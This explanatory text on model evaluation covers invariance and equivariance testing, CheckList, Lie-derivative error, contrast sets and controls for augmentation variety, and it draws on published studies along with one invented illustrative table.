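When the choice is unclear, developers can train both kinds of network at several budgets, measured in hours on their own hardware, and compare both the losses and how fast they fall as the budget grows. The network that does better in a single small test may do worse at a larger budget. On the curves that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh fitted, GemNet-OC has a lower loss than eSEN up to about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ operations and a higher loss above that.

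## Testing whether the intended invariance was learned

A developer who has trained a film-review classifier on pairs of reviews with "horror" and "romantic" swapped can first measure how often its answer changes when a program swaps those two words in new reviews. The developer can then repeat the measurement with changes that were not used in training, such as swaps of other genre words. Finally, the developer can reverse the opinion in a review and check that the classifier's answer also reverses, because a classifier that calls every review positive would pass both earlier tests.

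### How often the answer changes

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) turned this kind of testing into a general method called CheckList, which borrows from software testing. The tester lists abilities the model needs, such as handling names or negation, and writes up to three kinds of test for each. A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple examples with known answers. An *invariance test* makes a label-preserving edit and requires the same answer. A *directional test* makes an edit that should move the answer in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline should not make its sentiment more positive. Invariance tests and most directional tests don't need labels, so developers can run them on any text they have.

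In CheckList tests of sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, replacing one place name in a tweet with another changed the answer 7.0%, 20.8% and 14.8% of the time, respectively. These results date from 2019 and 2020, so they are weak evidence about today's services. Microsoft's developers had already tested their model extensively, but they found many unknown bugs in a five-hour CheckList session. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) applies software testing of this kind to in-context learning, where a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt.

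In the invariance tests, Ribeiro and colleagues counted a failure only if the predicted label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1. A review that goes from 51% to 49% positive passes, which is reasonable because the model was undecided. But a review that goes from 95% to 55% also passes, although the edit had a large effect. It's better to record the average size of the change in probability as well as the share of changed labels, and to take the same measurements on the model before it is trained on edited pairs.

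A small test can also miss a real problem. If a swap changes 3% of a model's answers, the chance of seeing no change in 100 random reviews is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%.

### Measuring equivariance error

For rotations and other programmable changes, developers can measure the *equivariance error*, the average size of the difference between f(gx) and g′f(x). The result depends on which transformations they try. For instance, testing only whole-pixel shifts misses the aliasing that appears when images shift by a fraction of a pixel.

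In *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues avoid choosing a size for the transformation by measuring how fast the output starts to change as the transformation begins. The Lie derivative of a model f at an input x is

Lf(x) = d/dt [g′₋ₜ f(gₜx)] at t = 0,

where gₜ transforms the input by an amount t, such as an angle, and g′₋ₜ undoes the matching change in the output. The *local equivariance error* is the average of ‖Lf(x)‖² over the data, divided by the number of output values.

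Suppose a model computes a² + 2b² for a point (a, b) and should ignore rotations around the origin. A small rotation by an angle t moves the point by about t × (−b, a), so the output changes at the rate 2a(−b) + 4b(a), or 2ab. This rate is 2 at the point (1, 1) and 0 at (1, 0). If the data contain only these two points, the local equivariance error is the mean of the squared rates, (2² + 0²)/2, or 2. A quarter turn takes (1, 0) to (0, 1) and changes the output from 1 to 2, so a rate of zero at (1, 0) doesn't mean that the model ignores all rotations of that point. To guarantee invariance to all rotations, the rate must be zero at every input, as it is for the model a² + b².

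The error also depends on the scale of the outputs. Dividing every output by 10 divides the error by 100 without making the model any more invariant, so a fair comparison needs outputs on the same scale.

Gruver and colleagues measured the equivariance error of 410 pretrained image classifiers. More accurate models tended to be more equivariant to shifts. At equal accuracy, they found no significant difference between convolutional networks and vision transformers, even though shift equivariance was the original reason for using convolution. Blurring before downsampling reduced the error of a ResNet-50, but larger models, more data and better training methods reduced error more. Most of these comparisons are between published models that differ in several ways, so they don't prove that better equivariance makes a model more accurate.

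The models were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and the gap grew on out-of-distribution data such as medical images of tissue and retinas. The gap was about as large for convolutional networks as for vision transformers. Developers should therefore measure equivariance on the kind of images the model will receive in use, since measurements on training images will probably look too good.

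A later paper, *Local Equivariance Error-Based Metrics for Evaluating Sampling-Frequency-Independent Property of Neural Network* (2025), uses the same error to check whether a network behaves consistently when its input signal is sampled at a different rate.

### Changes that training left out

A low error on the trained change doesn't show how far the invariance extends. To find out, the developer has to leave something out of training and test the model on it:

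| Left out of training | Example |
|---|---|
| An edit type | Training replaces genre words, and the test inserts them |
| A strength | Training rotates tissue images by quarter turns, and the test rotates them by 45 degrees |
| A class | Training rotates every type of tissue except one, and the test rotates that one |
| A whole cue | Training changes the genre, and the test changes the lead actor's name |

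Joshi and He held out edit types in this way. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, went further by training BERT on CheckList's own tests. They held out single behaviours, such as ignoring people's names, and then whole classes of behaviour, such as everything to do with negation. Their score is the harmonic mean of the average pass rate and the result on ordinary test data, so it is low if either one is low. These are the scores in percent for BERT trained first on ordinary data and then on a mixture of ordinary data and CheckList tests:

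| Task | No CheckList training | Trained behaviours | New behaviours | New classes of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 72.9 | 93.9 | 90.0 | 80.4 |
| Duplicate questions | 74.7 | 94.3 | 79.2 | 75.9 |
| Reading comprehension | 67.6 | 89.8 | 68.2 | 63.5 |

For reading comprehension, the 22-point gain on trained behaviours almost disappeared on new behaviours. A developer who tested only with new examples of the trained behaviours would have missed this. For sentiment, much of the gain carried over.

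A held-out test can also be unfairly hard. The duplicate-question tests include the pair "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?", which mean the same, and the pair "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" and "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?", which don't. A model trained only on pairs like the first may learn that swapping the names always produces a duplicate, and get all the pairs like the second wrong. This failure comes from a cue in the training edits, so testing a model trained on neither kind is also worthwhile.

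The opposite mistake is to hold out a change that closely resembles a trained one. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, tested image classifiers on motion blur, which none of their augmentations contained. Colour changes didn't help much, but augmentations that moved or bent the image helped considerably, because the augmentation program sometimes overlaid several shifted copies of a photograph, which looks much like blur.

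Mintun and colleagues compared 512 combinations of augmentations on 15 standard distortions. For 12 of the distortions, a network's error correlated with the distance from the distortion to the most similar augmented example (rank correlation above 0.6). As a control, they built a new benchmark from distortions chosen to be unlike the standard ones. Augmentation methods designed for robustness did much worse on it, though some still beat the baseline. A developer can apply the same control by choosing held-out changes that differ from the training changes in substance, not just in name.

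### Changes that should matter

Some models do give nearly constant answers in practice. When Luz de Araujo and Roth trained a sentiment model further on only invariance and directional tests, it called 95% of ordinary film-review sentences negative, although only 47% were. On CheckList's simple labelled examples, it called just 0.3% negative. In reading comprehension, further training on CheckList tests alone reduced the share of exactly correct answers on ordinary questions from 84.6% to 3.8%, although the model still passed most of the CheckList tests. Mixing ordinary examples into this training kept the share at 83.4%.

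Directional tests can expose an unresponsive model. In the 2020 study, adding a clearly negative phrase to a tweet raised the positive score from Google's service by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of cases. But some of these tests are almost impossible to fail. A test that fails only when confidence rises is unlikely to detect anything if the model is already 97% confident, the average in Luz de Araujo and Roth's experiments.

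*Contrast sets* are a stricter check. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small changes to test items from ten datasets, usually changing the correct label. The experts had created most of these datasets themselves. Each edit typically took one to three minutes. The experts didn't check their edits against a model, to avoid collecting only that model's mistakes.

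The main measure is *consistency*, the share of groups in which the model gets the original and every edited version right. Suppose each group has four items and a model is 90% accurate on each. If its errors are independent, it gets all four right in 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the groups. If its errors all fall in the same groups, consistency is 90%, and if no two errors share a group, it is 60%.

Comparing a model's measured consistency with the value expected if its errors were independent can help diagnose the model. BERT got 93.8% of original film reviews and 84.2% of edited ones right, so independent errors would give a consistency of 79.0%, close to the measured 77.8%. The gap was much larger for a parser, a program that analyses grammar. It had to decide, for example, that "with forks" belongs to "ate" in "We ate spaghetti with forks", while "with meatballs" belongs to "spaghetti". Its accuracy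 was 64.7% on the originals and 46.0% on the edited sentences, so independent errors would give a consistency of 29.8%, but the measured figure was only 17.3%. The parser probably often gave the same answer to both versions, so being right on one made it wrong on the other. In the extreme case, a classifier that always gives the same answer has 50% accuracy on label-flipping pairs and a consistency of zero.

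People scored 94.3% on the original film reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones, so the edits did not simply make the reviews harder to understand. But on Quoref, a reading task, people's scores fell by 6.8 points, so difficulty may explain part of the models' 15-point drop. Gardner and colleagues stress that contrast sets can reveal a failure but can't confirm that a model is right, because nobody can write every relevant edit.

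Language models can also fail to respond to edits that should change their answers. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) changed single words in 50 public programming problems, for instance from "max" to "min", and gave the altered problems to six language models. About 46% of the resulting programs passed the tests for the original problems, which suggests that the models had solved the familiar problem instead of the altered one. When the descriptive function name was also replaced with a neutral one, the pass rate fell to 34%, so the name had been a strong cue.

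They count the other 54% as having reacted to the change, but this probably overstates how many programs were right, because a program with an ordinary bug also fails the original tests. The models failed about 8% to 15% of the problems even before any change. Running the code on new tests written for the altered problems would separate the correct programs from the buggy ones. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

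*Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) calls a text model fickle if harmless edits change its answer and obstinate if it keeps its answer after the meaning changes. Training against one of these errors can increase the other, so the paper proposes training against both together. Tramèr and colleagues had already found the same trade-off with digit classifiers that kept their answers after the digit itself had changed.

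### A model that has lost one cue

The table below gives invented results, in percentages, for four film-review classifiers. The first five rows give the share of answers that change after an edit.

| Test on new reviews | Before edited pairs | Model under test | Genre invariance learned | Always "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap "horror" and "romantic" | 18 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Swap "western" and "slasher" | 17 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
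| Add a neutral remark about fake blood | 15 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Change the lead actor's name | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Reverse the opinion | 91 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Accuracy, same source | 92 | 91 | 91 | 50 |
| Accuracy, kitchen appliances | 80 | 84 | 84 | 50 |

The model no longer uses the difference between "horror" and "romantic", but it responds to the other signs of genre as much as before. It has lost one cue without learning the intended invariance. It still responds when opinions are reversed, so it has not become unresponsive in general.

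The actor's name still affects the third model, but the name is a separate cue, so this isn't evidence against the model's genre invariance. The developer needs to remove this effect only if names shouldn't matter either.

Accuracy on appliance reviews rose equally in the model that lost one cue and the model that learned the invariance, so that test alone can't distinguish them. If the developer now adds "western" and "slasher" to the training pairs, those words can no longer serve as a held-out test, and the next round will need new words.

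### Passes that have another explanation

If the same people wrote the training edits and the test edits, a model can pass by learning their habits. Gardner and colleagues list the writing styles of small groups of annotators among the biases that a dataset can have, and a generator's style can have the same effect if it wrote both sets. A second test set can control for this if it comes from new editors who haven't seen the training edits, or from people or a different model if a generator wrote the originals. Suppose training raises accuracy from 85% to 95% on edits by the original editors, but only from 85% to 87% on edits by new ones. Most of the 10-point gain then came from the original editors' habits. Gardner and colleagues kept their contrast sets out of training for a related reason, because similar training examples could give a model new shortcuts.

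Augmentation can also improve accuracy on out-of-distribution data just by adding variety to the training set. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (*How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, 2022) took one photograph from each of ten classes and trained a network to recognise rotated copies of them. Adding mirror images and random crops improved its accuracy on new rotations, although no rotation can produce a mirror image or a crop. Random crops also helped the network classify rotated versions of photographs it had never seen. A developer who added crops and tested only accuracy on rotated images might conclude that the crops had taught the network about rotation.

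Similarly, in text, *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) reports that looser, more varied rewrites improved sentiment classification on out-of-distribution data more than minimal edits did. Loose rewrites change many things at once, which makes them less precise about which features should not matter, so their advantage probably comes at least partly from variety.

To control for variety, the developer can train another model on the same number of examples with an unrelated change, such as crops instead of rotations. For edited text, the control model is trained on the same number of unedited examples from the original source. Huang, Liu and Bowman made this comparison and found no advantage for edited pairs. If the control model gains as much accuracy on the outside data, the first model's gain is not evidence that it learned the intended invariance. The developer should also run the invariance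 tests on the control model. If the edits had a real effect, the model trained on them should change its answers less often than the control model does.
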